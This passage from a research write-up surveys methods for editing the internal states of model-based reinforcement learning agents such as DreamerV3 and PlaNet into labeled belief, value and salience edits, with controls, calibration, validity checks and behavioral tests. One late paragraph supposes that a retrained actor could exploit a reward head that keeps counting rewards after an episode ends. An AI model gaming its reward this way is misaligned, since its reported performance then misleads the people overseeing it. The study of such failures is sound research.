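The translation needs a restriction too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an arbitrarily flexible translation can match any network to any algorithm. In experiments on a task where a language model must complete a sentence with the right name, such translations reached 100% agreement with the algorithm even though the models had random, untrained weights. Allowing only linear translations avoids this, but may miss information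 that a network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose "onion" representations are clearly non-linear. DreamerV3's sequence model is also recurrent.

A modular agent makes the problem easier because its architecture mostly determines which part corresponds to which term. Before testing any edit, the experimenter assigns the latent state to b, the transition model to T and the reward head to R. Experiments are still needed to check whether these assignments are right and to find where in the latent state a particular fact is stored.

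### Overwriting and adding

Geiger and colleagues also classify edits by what they do to a mechanism. A hard intervention fixes a variable at a constant, as when Mini and colleagues held an activation in channel 55 at +5.5. A soft intervention, such as editing T or R, replaces the mechanism that computes the variable. Adding a vector is a more general kind of edit, because the new value depends on the old one.

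Clamped edits that overwrite a variable behave differently from those that add a vector to it. Overwriting twice has the same effect as overwriting once, but adding a vector twice doubles the shift. The maze agent computes its activations afresh from each picture, so added vectors don't accumulate across steps. DreamerV3 uses hₜ to compute hₜ₊₁, so a vector added to hₜ at every step can accumulate. If the sequence model copied its memory forward perfectly, the shift after ten steps would be ten times the intended size. To keep the shift constant, an experimenter can overwrite hₜ with a value computed from an unedited run.

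Geiger and colleagues point out that adding a steering vector can also push a network's activations outside the range that any input produces. It could even change activations that are the same for every input, which swapping values between inputs would never do. Such an edit may control the network well without showing anything about how it normally works. This is a reason to build edits from recorded activations wherever possible.

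### Belief edits

The surest way to edit a belief is to replace the agent's latent state with one from a run in which the fact in question differs. The experimenter makes two copies of a maze that differ only in where the cheese is. The agent acts in the first, and a program repeats its actions in the second while the same world model processes the second maze's pictures. At each step, the program copies hₜ and zₜ from the second run into the first, just before the actor uses them.

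As long as the two mice stay in step, the actor receives exactly what it would receive in the second maze. The edited agent therefore matches an agent with a changed b and the same R, provided that both mazes give the same reward for the same outcome. However, the edit does no more than showing the agent the second maze's pictures would do. The method also fails if the mazes have different walls, because a step that succeeds in one may fail in the other, and it ends when the mouse in the second maze reaches its cheese.

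The effects of a one-off substitution can carry over into later states, as *VIGOR* (2026) notes of disturbances to DreamerV3's input picture. But the next picture contradicts the edit by showing the cheese in its real place, and the encoder may correct the error at once. The edit should last longer when the cheese is out of sight, since the agent then has only its memory to rely on.

To change one fact and leave the rest of the latent state alone, an experimenter can use a probe. A linear probe is a weight vector w, fitted to recorded activations so that w · h + c predicts some quantity y, such as the horizontal position of a ball. Moving h along w changes the prediction. The smallest move that changes it by δ is

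h′ = h + δw / ‖w‖²

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026), Zhang tested moves of this kind in a learned world model. The study covers two models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each frame into 16 discrete tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next tokens. DIAMOND generates frames by removing noise. Zhang recorded activations for 10,000 frames of each game and took the true positions and scores from the Atari console's memory.

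The study reports probe accuracy as R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For Breakout, the best linear probe of IRIS scored 0.9994 for the paddle's position, 0.85 for the ball's horizontal position and 0.58 for its vertical position. DIAMOND's scores were similar. A probe of the raw pixels did nearly as well on the paddle (0.9989) but failed on the ball, with a negative R², so the models extract the ball's position from the picture. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball also failed (−0.27), while a small non-linear network scored 0.91. Moving that layer's activations in a straight line would therefore probably not produce the intended ball position, even though the layer encodes where the ball is.

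Zhang then added α times the normalized probe direction to the activations of one IRIS layer during Breakout and measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions with and without the edit. α and the KL divergence correlated at r = 0.97 for both ball coordinates and for the paddle. At α = 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions when it predicts, and suggests that it relies more on the paddle.

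The evidence for a belief edit is weaker than the correlation suggests. A larger push in almost any direction should disturb the predictions more, and the study reports no results for random directions. It also measures how much the predictions changed, but not whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place. The comparison with the paddle may also be unequal, because a push of length α changes a probe's reading by α‖w‖, so the same α can correspond to a large move of the paddle and a small move of the ball. Choosing α for each object to produce equal displacements would remove this difference.

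The experiment also does not test behavior. According to *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), which introduced IRIS, the policy takes reconstructed images as input. An edit inside the transformer can therefore affect the policy only when the transformer generates the frames, which happens in simulation.

Substitution and probing also work together. Instead of choosing δ, the experimenter takes the value along the probe direction from a second run:

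h′ = h + ŵ(ŵ · (h_source − h)), with ŵ = w / ‖w‖

The edit changes the activation only along ŵ. Geiger and colleagues call the general version of this edit a distributed interchange intervention. They also describe distributed alignment search, which finds the directions without a probe by testing swaps directly. This is an advantage because a probe can detect information that the network doesn't use.

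The remaining recipe changes what the agent represents about the effects of its actions. In PlaNet, the experimenter can do this during the search. Whenever a simulated mouse steps toward a particular wall, the program replaces the predicted latent state with one recorded on the far side. PlaNet would then plan routes through the wall, although its estimate of the present stays the same. The last part of this section explains why the replacement should feed into the next simulated step as well as the reward head.

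### Value edits

In a planner such as PlaNet, a value edit can add a bonus to the output of the reward head:

r̂′(s) = r̂(s) + c · g(s)

Here g(s) is close to 1 when the latent state s shows the mouse at the key and close to 0 otherwise, and c sets the size of the bonus. A classifier like those in *Dream to Remember* (2026), which adapts robot policies inside a world model, could serve as g. For each task, a small classifier on top of the frozen encoder predicts whether a latent state satisfies the task, and its output serves as the reward for simulated steps. Its training examples of success are states recorded after the robot completed the task.

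A classifier of this kind keeps returning 1 after success, so a planner could collect the bonus again at every step it stays on the key. *Dream to Remember* ends a simulation once the classifier's confidence passes 0.90. PlaNet's simulations all have the same length, so it would be simpler to give the bonus only on the first arrival.

Some agents learn many tasks and take a vector that specifies the current one. Swapping this vector seems an easy way to change what the agent values, but it depends on which parts receive the vector. In *TD-MPC2* (2023), all five components do. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) writes them out, with e as the task vector:

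- Encoder: z = h(s, e)
- Dynamics: z′ = d(z, a, e)
- Reward: r̂ = R(z, a, e)
- Policy: â = π(z, e)
- Action value: q̂ = Q(z, a, e)

Swapping e everywhere can therefore change both how the agent encodes the scene and what it predicts will happen, which makes the edit a mixture. The experimenter could swap e only in the last three components, but the reward function would then receive latent states encoded for a different task, a combination that did not occur in training. Dreamer 4 avoids most of this difficulty because its task embedding can affect the predicted world only through the agent's actions.

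DreamerV3 has no task vector and doesn't use its reward head when it acts, so a value edit has to go through the actor. One possible method is to train a second actor that values something else and find out how its activations differ:

1. Freeze the world model and edit the reward head, for example with the bonus for keys above.
2. Make two copies of the actor and critic. Train one pair in imagination with the original reward head and the other with the edited head, using the same random numbers and the same number of steps.
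3. Run both actors on the same set of latent states D and record the activations of one layer, A(s) for the first actor and A′(s) for the second.
4. Compute the mean difference u = mean over s in D of (A′(s) − A(s)).
5. Add αu to that layer of the original actor while it acts.

No published study appears to have tried this proposal, although parts of it have precedents. Freezing the world model is necessary because the agent's representation of the world could otherwise change along with its goals. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), for example, the task's reward also updates the shared world model when Dreamer agents adapt to a task from a few examples. Hafner and colleagues already freeze Dreamer 4's transformer at this stage.

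*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) gives evidence that the retraining can work. It improves robot policies inside a world model that isn't tied to any task, with rewards from a separate vision-language model. These policies succeeded 52.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for policies trained on about 500 real attempts with true rewards. The gains were larger with more accurate world models, but the reward model's poor judgments limited them on one group of tasks. An edited reward head that misidentifies keys would limit the proposed method in the same way.

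The label on u is less certain than the label on an edited planner. Training rewarded the second actor for different outcomes, so in that sense it has different values. But u is an average of the differences between two networks, and those differences can include other things the second actor learned. For instance, it may have become better at detecting keys, so adding u to the original actor could change what it detects as well as what it pursues.

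Averaging can also cancel out the relevant change. Suppose retraining raises the score for "left" by 1 and lowers the score for "right" by 1 when the key is on the left, and does the opposite when the key is on the right. If D contains equally many states of each kind, the mean difference is zero. The method works only if the layer contains something that changes the same way in both cases, such as a signal that keys are worth pursuing.

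The experimenter can also use the retrained actor to check u, by testing whether the edited original chooses roughly the same actions as the retrained actor on latent states outside D. If it does, u satisfies the definition of a value edit over that range as well as the retrained actor does. Otherwise, the experimenter should discard u, even if it reliably sends the mouse to the key.

Some belief edits to the same actor should be made by the same method as the value edits, with the dynamics predictor edited during retraining and the reward head unchanged. Otherwise every value edit would be an average over two actors and every belief edit would be a recorded state, so a classifier might learn to recognize the method instead of the difference between beliefs and values.

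### Salience and random edits

A salience edit leaves b, T and R alone and changes the rule that turns them into an action. One version multiplies the probability of any action that leads toward an object:

π′(a | x) ∝ π(a | x) · exp(k · m(a, x))

Here m is 1 if the action reduces the straight-line distance to the key and 0 otherwise. With k = 1.1, the odds of stepping toward the key roughly triple, so a probability of 0.2 becomes about 0.43. In a network, this means adding k to some of the output layer's activations.

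The formula resembles a reward for approaching the key, but it applies at a different time. If each step toward the key earned a bonus, the planner would count that bonus throughout its simulated futures and choose a route accordingly. The salience edit affects only the step the agent is about to take. In PlaNet, the experimenter should therefore apply the pull after the search. A bonus inside the search would be a value edit, and a biased starting distribution might have no effect by the time the search had settled on its best candidates.

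This edit is easy to label but rather artificial, because it acts on the output, while a real attraction might begin much earlier. One could instead amplify the encoder's activations where the key appears in the picture. That seems closer to the ordinary meaning of salience, but it could also change where the agent represents the key to be. Nobody appears to have tested either version as a labeled edit.

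Random edits show what an edit does merely by disturbing the network. For an edit that adds a vector u, the experimenter draws a vector g of independent random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and rescales it to the same length:

u_random = ‖u‖ · g / ‖g‖

WorldModelLens already supports adding random noise, though the user would have to do the rescaling.

Two edits of equal length can disrupt the network by different amounts. Activations often vary much more in some directions than in others, so an edit in a random direction may have almost no effect or may produce a state that the network never encounters. A second control avoids this by using the rescaled difference between two latent states recorded at unrelated moments. Challagundla and colleagues list DreamerV3's latent state as categorical, meaning that zₜ consists of choices among discrete options, so zₜ needs its own control.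 Adding a small amount to every entry would produce values that don't represent a choice. A suitable random edit changes the same number of choices as the belief edit, but picks them at random.

### Matching the first effect

Even with these controls, one type of edit might be stronger than another. If value edits usually turned the mouse around and belief edits only made it hesitate, a classifier could separate them by strength without learning anything about beliefs or values. Making the edits equal in length wouldn't prevent this, because a vector in the latent state and a bonus in a reward head aren't measured in the same units.

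The experimenter can instead match edits by their first effect on behavior. Suppose the unedited mouse turns toward the key at a fork with probability 0.2. For each edit, a program adjusts the strength until this probability averages 0.6 across calibration mazes. It can start with one strength that is too low and one that is too high, then repeatedly halve the gap between them. The edits then have the same average effect on the first decision, so any later differences must come from something other than the size of that effect. The calibration mazes should not appear in the later tests.

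For PlaNet, the proportion of mazes in which the first action changes is easier to match, because the search may return the same action until the edit is strong enough to reverse a ranking. Random edits may not favor the key at any strength, but they can match the total change in the action probabilities, whatever its direction.

Matching can also hide a problem. An edit that needs an enormous α to reach 0.6 has probably pushed the activations far outside their normal range, which makes its label doubtful. The experimenter should set a maximum strength in advance and report how many edits of each type failed to reach the target. The experimenter should also match one-off and clamped edits separately, and include both in every type so that duration doesn't reveal the type either.

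### When both labels fit

For some edits, no amount of care produces a single correct label. Consider a planner that scores a sequence of actions by the distance between the predicted end state ŝ and a goal g, and prefers the smallest distance. One experimenter adds d to every predicted end state. Another leaves the predictions alone and subtracts d from the goal. The scores are identical:

|(ŝ + d) − g| = |ŝ − (g − d)|

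With a prediction of 3, a goal of 5 and d = 1, the first edit raises the prediction to 4, giving |4 − 5| = 1, and the second lowers the goal to 4, giving |3 − 4| = 1. The results also match for every other sequence of actions, so both planners rank the options alike and make the same choice. The first edit is a belief edit because it changes what the agent predicts, and the second is a value edit because it changes what the agent aims for. Each edit satisfies both definitions, and no test of this planner's behavior can tell them apart.

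Real planners come close to this case. *CausalDreamer* (2026) describes DINO-WM as planning in the features of a frozen image encoder and V-JEPA 2 as planning on top of a video encoder. When such a planner scores a sequence by the distance between the predicted and goal embeddings, the equation applies with vectors in place of numbers. It may not apply when the agent learns its measure of distance, as in *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024). A learned distance can depend on where the two points are as well as on the gap between them, so moving one point forward may not have the same effect as moving the other back.

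Edits to the world model can have the same problem. If an edit changes each predicted state s to φ(s) just before the reward head receives it, the state's score is R(φ(s)). This is equivalent to leaving the state unedited and changing the reward function to R′(s) = R(φ(s)). An edit to the dynamics should therefore also feed into the next simulated step, so that the altered state affects what the agent predicts next. A fixed change to the reward function generally can't reproduce that effect.

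If the planner also uses the predicted state for something other than measuring distance to the goal, this can show whether an edit is better described as changing the belief or the goal. For example, the goal-distance planner could also have a penalty for ending at 4, where there is a trap. After the belief edit, the planner predicts that the sequence that really ends at 3 will end in the trap, so it avoids that sequence. After the goal edit, it still predicts that the sequence will end at 3, so the penalty doesn't apply. Comparing plans of different lengths can also separate the two descriptions. If the belief edit adds 1 at every simulated step and the dynamics carry each shift forward, the predicted end state moves by 2 in a two-step plan and by 4 in a four-step plan, and no single change to the goal matches both.

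The agent's internals may also differ even when its behavior is the same. An agent whose predictions are all off by d will be wrong about each new observation, while an agent with a shifted goal will predict as well as before. WorldModelLens can measure this prediction error in agents like PlaNet and DreamerV3 as the divergence between the latent state the agent predicts and the one it infers from the next image. A frozen planner that doesn't respond to its own errors will still act the same in both cases.

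These pairs are worth keeping separately because they can be used to check the classifier. Its accuracy on them should be no better than chance. If it distinguishes the members of a pair using behavior alone, it must be using an accidental difference in how the experimenter ran the trials.

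## Checking that the named parts do their named jobs

The edits described so far are labeled according to the part of the agent they change. Overwriting DreamerV3's latent state counts as a belief edit because that state is supposed to hold facts about the world. But a designer names a part for its intended job, and training may also give it other jobs. If the latent state also records how good a situation is for the agent, an edit to it may change values along with beliefs.

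### How value gets into a world model

In DreamerV3, the reward head's errors also train the encoder. For an encoder with weights φ, the adjustment is roughly

∂L_reward/∂φ = (∂L_reward/∂zₜ)(∂zₜ/∂φ)

Suppose yellow cheese earns a reward of 10 and orange cheese earns nothing. The two look so similar that confusing them adds little to the decoder's loss, but the reward head can't predict rewards unless the encoder represents them differently. The gradient from the reward head therefore trains the encoder to separate the two colors, and it may also create a direction in the latent state that represents something like "reward nearby".

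Such a direction can interfere with an edit made using a probe. If the reward head were linear, with r̂ = u · s + b, then moving the state by δw/‖w‖² to change the cheese's position would also change the predicted reward by δ(u · w)/‖w‖². Nothing in training makes u and w perpendicular. Some of this change may be appropriate, since the predicted reward should rise if the edit puts the cheese right next to the mouse. The label is in doubt only if the predicted reward changes by more than the new position explains.

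Some world models learn almost entirely from signals of this kind. A model (r̃, p̃) is called value equivalent to the real environment (r, p) if, for every state s, every policy π in some set and every function v in another set,

r̃_π(s) + γ E_p̃[v(s′)] = r_π(s) + γ E_p[v(s′)]

A model trained only to predict value can get these sums right without describing the world. With a discount of 0.9, cheese worth 9 one step away and cheese worth 10 two steps away both have a present value of 8.1, so the model could represent them identically. That representation wouldn't separate the cheese's distance from its worth, so an edit to it would have no clear label.

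MuZero also learns to predict the reward at each step, so it would have to distinguish these two cases. But it could still represent a red room and a blue room identically if they are equally far from the cheese and require the same moves. No edit could then make the agent "believe" it was in the blue room, because its latent state would not record the color.

DreamerV3 is safer because it also has to reconstruct the image. Hafner and colleagues blocked each kind of gradient in turn and found that performance depends mostly on the reconstruction signal. They measured performance, so the result doesn't show how much value information the standard agent's latent state contains. But it suggests that an experimenter could block the reward and value gradients without badly hurting performance.

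Labels would be cleaner if reward and value errors never reached the encoder or the sequence model. Training the world model twice on the same recordings with the same random numbers, once with rewards for cheese and once with rewards for keys, would then produce exactly the same latent states. The latent state therefore couldn't encode which object earns the reward, although it could still encode where both objects are.

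Two smaller leaks would remain. The continue predictor learns when episodes end, so if reaching the cheese ends the episode, its errors still mark cheese as special. Fixed-length episodes would remove this leak. The recordings also leak, because an agent that seeks cheese collects more pictures of it, and using recordings from a policy that ignores reward would prevent that. With these changes, the latent state may represent small but important objects less precisely.

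Some newer Dreamer variants have no decoder. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* describes NE-Dreamer, which predicts the next output of its encoder, and R2-Dreamer, which aligns the latent state with the encoder's current output. Both add a term that stops the representation from collapsing. However, their training target is itself a learned embedding, so training gives a weaker guarantee that the latent state describes the scene than reconstructing an image would. An experimenter who uses them also has to train a separate probe or decoder to inspect an edit.

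### When one reward changes

An agent with a separate dynamics model and reward head should be able to respond sensibly when only the reward changes. Neuroscientists use a similar idea to distinguish planning from habit in people and rodents. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) turned it into a test for reinforcement learning called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA).

The environment has two terminal states, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. Around T1 is a zone that the agent can enter but not leave. The experiment has three phases:

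1. T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2. The agent can start anywhere.
2. T1 now gives 1 and T2 still gives 2. The agent starts only inside the zone around T1.
3. The rewards stay as they were in phase 2, but the agent can start anywhere again.

During phase 2, the agent finds out that T1 has lost most of its value but never sees the rest of the environment. A planner should combine this with what it already knows and head for T2 from almost anywhere outside the zone. An agent that has only learned which actions tend to work will keep heading for T1, because those actions have never gone wrong where it used them.

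Van Seijen and colleagues scored agents during phase 3 by the fraction f of test episodes in which they reached T2 in time. The LoCA regret is

Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ

where Δ is the number of training steps between tests. In a grid of 25 × 4 squares, an agent that learned a model and planned thoroughly with it had a regret of zero, even when it learned ten times more slowly. Sarsa(λ), which learns action values without a model, had a regret of about 14,900 steps. An agent that learned the same model but updated only the value of its current square had a regret of about 1,700, so an accurate model wasn't enough without good planning.

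Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). They measured an agent's average return from starting points across the whole environment and called the agent adaptive if its average return was close to the best possible in both phase 1 and phase 2. They used phase 3 only to rule out simpler explanations for failure.

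They then ran PlaNet and DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, on a task in which a two-jointed arm had to bring its tip to one of two targets and keep it there. The agents saw only images. Both did well in phase 1 and failed to adapt in phase 2. MuZero had already failed the original test on a version of Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill.

### Why the agents failed

Wan and colleagues identified four causes, two of them in small grids where they could inspect the whole model. One is planning that updates values only for states the agent visits, so the new reward never affects the value of distant states. They think this partly explains MuZero's failure, because MuZero computes its value targets only along the paths it has taken.

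Another cause is that a dynamics model can absorb an agent's values. Wan and colleagues trained a model to predict where the agent would be two steps after an action. The second step depended on the agent's policy, which had learned in phase 1 to head for T1. The model therefore learned the agent's tendency to move toward T1 as if it were a fact about the environment, and it kept predicting this movement outside the zone after T1 had lost its value. Editing such a model would change a mixture of beliefs and old habits. DreamerV3's sequence model avoids this problem because it takes every action as an input.

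In the same grids, Sarsa(λ) collected more reward in phase 2 than either of the failing model-based agents. It kept walking to T1 and collecting a reward of 1 each time, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. A higher score therefore doesn't show that an agent is better at using what it has learned.

The other two causes affected PlaNet and DreamerV2 and came from the replay buffer, the store of past experience that the world model trains on. When Wan and colleagues kept the old experience, the buffer still contained many examples of T1 paying 4, so the reward head overestimated T1's new reward. When they cleared the buffer and refilled it with 50 random episodes at the start of each phase, the reward head learned the correct value for T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

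LoCA tests how an agent learns, so these failures don't show that PlaNet's dynamics and reward are inseparable. An experimenter who edits a frozen PlaNet changes the reward directly and lets the planner respond. But the forgetting suggests that retraining is a risky way to edit values. An experimenter who trained a reward head only on examples of T1, intending to change one reward, might also erase the agent's knowledge that T2 is worth 2. Adding a bonus to the head's output avoids this.

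### Two repairs

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, changed the agent's replay buffer so that each new experience replaces the oldest one from nearby states instead of the oldest overall. A small network, trained on random exploration, estimates which states are near each other. New experience around T1 then replaces old experience around T1, and the buffer keeps its experience around T2.

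PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences, so removing single moments would leave gaps. The program instead deletes only the outdated rewards from each sequence, and the reward head doesn't train on the missing values. Both agents then came close to the best possible return in phase 2. DreamerV2's predicted reward for T1 fell to about 1, compared with about 2.5 with a large ordinary buffer. With a small ordinary buffer, it predicted T1's reward correctly but forgot T2's.

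The tasks were fairly easy. Random exploration covered them well, only the rewards changed, and the arm needed about 25 actions on average to reach a target. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues caution that longer tasks may also need better planning.

In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) instead divided the reward model. Their agent groups states by reward and gives each group its own reward head. In these experiments it consistently separated T1, T2 and everything else into three groups. When it detects an unexpected reward, it freezes the encoder, dynamics network and decoder and retrains only the head for the affected group. PlaNet and Dreamer agents with this design adapted faster than those with the local-forgetting buffer and used about as much memory and time as the ordinary agents.

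This is close to a labeled value edit because the retraining leaves the parts that represent the world untouched, but it changes weights, so it is not an activation edit. Alver and colleagues report similar results from a version with noisy rewards in which the zone around T1 became slippery in phase 2. An agent whose dynamics network is frozen can't learn that the floor is slippery. It could still do well because most of its test episodes start outside the zone, where the right choice is to go to T2 whether or not the floor is slippery.

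There is little evidence on newer agents. Alver and colleagues call their agent simply "Dreamer" and cite papers on each of its first three versions, so it is unclear whether their result is for DreamerV3. There appears to be no published LoCA result for Dreamer 4.

### The reward head remembers and the actor forgets

DreamerV3 can also fail when it is trained on tasks in sequence, even if nothing is deleted from its replay buffer. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained it this way on four small grid tasks. By the end, the agent still did well on three of them, but its average returns on SimpleCrossing were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three runs, all below the passing score of 0.6.

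To find out which part had forgotten, Nijjer measured how well the reward head distinguished success from ordinary moments:

D = (mean predicted reward at successful steps) − (mean predicted reward at steps with no reward)

For SimpleCrossing, the final D was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times its value just after the agent learned the task. Nijjer had predicted that the reward head would forget. Only the actor had lost the behavior. The critic still assigned high values to states from the old tasks, and the continue predictor still recognized when episodes ended.

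An agent's actor may not pursue what its reward head scores highly, so an experimenter has to check that it does before making any edits.

As training continued, the same situations also came to have different latent states, although the information in them remained. The reward head adapted to these changes because it was training at the same time. An edit vector or probe computed at one point in training may fail later. The experimenter should therefore freeze the agent and compute all edits from the frozen copy.

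Nijjer then tried to restore the lost skill without new experience. With the world model frozen, DreamerV3's usual actor training failed in all three runs. One run reached a return of 0.84 but fell to 0.38, another collapsed to zero, and the third never exceeded 0.57. A different method worked in all three. The actor made simulated attempts in the world model, the reward head and critic scored each one, and the actor learned to imitate the best quarter. Returns rose to between 0.85 and 0.92 within 7,500 updates.

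This matters for the proposed value edit, which trains a second actor with an edited reward head and also relies on DreamerV3's usual training in a frozen world model. If the second actor never learns to seek keys, the difference between the two actors won't represent a preference for keys. Training it to imitate the best simulated attempts may be more reliable, but those attempts need to be graded carefully. Nijjer found that a simple score kept counting predicted rewards after an attempt had ended, in a task where 99.7% of simulated attempts ended within the 15-step horizon. The second actor could exploit an edited reward head in the same way. All of these results come from one preprint with three runs per condition and a 17-million-parameter world model.

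*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* studied how the agent stores and uses memories, and found small subnetworks, or circuits, that preserve full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. Edits based on these circuits changed the agent's behavior as intended 90% of the time on average. This shows that memory-related edits can be precise, but not how to label them. The circuits both store memories and act on them, so an edit could change how the agent acts on a memory without changing its beliefs. The method also edits the model's weights, so an experimenter would have to test whether changing activations in the same circuits works as well.

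### Separate parts without separate jobs

Drawing boundaries between parts doesn't guarantee that each part specializes. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two groups of 100 neurons. Each group received a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if the two had the same parity (both odd or both even) and the other if they didn't. The groups could solve this if each recognized its own digit and sent the other group only that digit's parity.

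Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that the network could use. They measured structural separation as

Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p)

which ranges from 0 for a fully connected network to 0.5 for two unconnected groups. They also measured specialization in three ways: by retraining a small output layer to name one of the digits, by finding which weights mattered for each digit, and by checking whether a group's activity changed when the other group's digit did.

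In two of the measures, specialization began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections were present. The measure based on weights rose earlier but stayed low until that share fell to about 11%. At Q = 0.35, with roughly 18% of connections present, the groups showed little or no specialization, although a diagram of the network would still show two distinct modules.

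Unlike the two groups in this network, DreamerV3's decoder and reward head have separate training targets, which encourage them to specialize. But the latent state itself has no separate targets that would encourage it to split into specialized parts. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* similarly found that when recurrent networks had to remember two independent things, their neurons responded to a mixture of both unless training explicitly penalized shared information.

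*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) found that specialization emerges only when features of the environment are meaningfully separable, and more readily when the network has few resources. Specialization also changes over time as information moves through the network. The need for separable features suggests a way to train agents for labeled edits. If cheese is always good and always in the upper right, the agent gains nothing by representing its position, identity and worth separately. Varying where the objects are, and which of them earns a reward in different training tasks, would make separate representations useful. The agent's input would have to indicate the current task, because the reward depends on it.

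### Four checks on an edit

None of these studies shows whether a particular edit is labeled correctly, so the experimenter should check each edit before using it to train a classifier. The four checks below are a proposal, and no published study appears to have used all of them to accept or reject labeled edits. They apply most directly to an edit meant to change one fact, such as the cheese's position. Let s′ be the edited latent state, and let s* be the latent state from a run in which the cheese really is in the new position.

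The experimenter can start by decoding s′ into a picture. The cheese should appear in the new position and nothing else should move. But decoders often draw small objects badly. *FOCUS*, which gives a robot's world model separate representations of objects, found that Dreamer's decoder drew a can and a banana as cloudy patches. Errors on small objects add little to the total error, since cheese that is 4 pixels wide and 4 high covers only 0.4% of a 64 × 64 picture. The experimenter should measure the error around the cheese separately and confirm its position with a probe that wasn't used to make the edit. Even a perfect picture can't show whether the edit also changed the agent's values, or whether the actor uses the same information as the decoder.

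The next check concerns reward. With the state held fixed, a belief edit should leave the predicted reward unchanged. For an edit to the latent state, however, this is true automatically, because the edit doesn't touch the reward head. Running the head on a fixed set of recorded states before and after the edit can catch a programming error but not much else. It is more informative to compute

r̂(s′) − r̂(s*)

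If the edit changed only the cheese's position, the difference should be close to zero. A large difference suggests that the edit also moved the state along a reward-related direction. Most states in a maze have no reward, so the experimenter should concentrate on states where the mouse is about to reach the cheese. In DreamerV3, passing this check doesn't rule out a direct effect on the actor. The actor's probabilities for s′ and s* should also match, so comparing them helps.

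In the third check, the experimenter runs the world model forward from the original and edited states, using the same actions and random numbers in both runs, and compares the imagined futures. After a belief edit about position, the cheese should stay in its new place throughout the edited future, and simulated mice that reach that place should find the cheese. A value edit should leave the two futures the same. The experimenter fixes the actions because otherwise a value edit would change the future by changing what the agent does.

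World models can also change objects in their predictions without being edited. In *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating* (2022), DreamerV2 received 15 frames and predicted the next 35 several times with the same actions. Its predictions distorted objects' shapes and changed their colors. The experimenter should measure how much several unedited futures differ, then accept only differences after an edit that clearly exceed that variation. The experimenter also learns little from this check about behavior in DreamerV3, because its dynamics predictor doesn't run when the agent acts.

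Finally, the experimenter can measure how much the next real picture surprises the world model:

surprise = KL[q(zₜ₊₁ | hₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₁) ‖ p(zₜ₊₁ | hₜ₊₁)]

If the agent now represents cheese on the left but the picture shows it on the right, surprise should rise. A value edit should not change surprise if the actions stay the same. But a false belief about something out of sight causes no surprise until the agent looks, and a false belief about a wall may cause none until the agent walks into it. Random edits can also increase surprise by producing states the model has never encountered. Decoding both distributions helps distinguish these from belief edits, because after a belief edit the distributions should disagree mainly about the cheese. Small effects may still be hard to detect, since DreamerV3's training stops reducing surprise once it falls below 1.

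These checks are better at finding unintended changes in belief than at identifying value edits. In PlaNet, a value edit has a recognizable pattern because it changes the predicted rewards but not the decoded state, the imagined futures or the surprise. In DreamerV3, a value edit has to be made in the actor, which comes after everything that the four checks measure. A salience edit or a random edit to the actor would therefore produce the same results on all four checks.

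## Designing behavioral tests that separate the edits

The four checks can't tell edits to DreamerV3's actor apart, so the experimenter also has to watch what the agent does. A behavioral test changes something about the agent's situation, such as where a reward is, and records whether the agent changes course. Each type of edit should produce a particular response, but a real agent may not respond that way. Before relying on a test, the experimenter should therefore measure how often it is wrong on edits whose labels are known. Nobody appears to have done this yet for the tests below, and their predictions come from argument and arithmetic.

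### A mouse at a fork

A mouse stands at a fork and can visit only one of the two arms. A piece of cheese worth 10 is out of sight, and the agent represents it as being in the left arm with probability p = 0.9 and in the right arm otherwise. A coin worth 2 lies in plain view in the right arm. The agent compares expected rewards:

score(left) = p × 10

score(right) = (1 − p) × 10 + 2

Left scores 9 and right scores 3, so the mouse goes left. Now consider three edits:

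- A belief edit lowers p to 0.2. Left scores 2 and right scores 10.
- A value edit leaves p alone and makes cheese worth 1. Left scores 0.9 and right scores 2.1.
- A salience edit leaves p and both rewards alone, but at the moment of choice it favors any step toward the visible coin as strongly as 9 extra points would. Left has 9 and right has 12.

The mouse turns right in all three cases.

### Contrary evidence

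Suppose the mouse comes across a trail of crumbs that is 99 times as likely to appear when the cheese is on the left as when it is on the right. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the cheese is on the left should rise by the same factor:

odds after = odds before × 99

In the mouse with the belief edit, the odds rise from 0.25 (0.2/0.8) to 24.75, which makes p about 0.96. Left now scores 9.6 and right 2.4, so the mouse goes left again. In the mouse with the value edit, the odds rise from 9 to 891, and left scores 1.0 and right 2.0. This mouse is almost certain where the cheese is but still prefers the coin. The mouse with the salience edit also keeps going right, because right scores 11.0 and left 10.0.

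This assumes a one-off belief edit, which the crumbs can correct. A clamped edit that sets p to 0.2 at every step overrides any evidence, so the scores stay at 2 and 10. This test therefore can't distinguish a clamped belief edit from a value edit.

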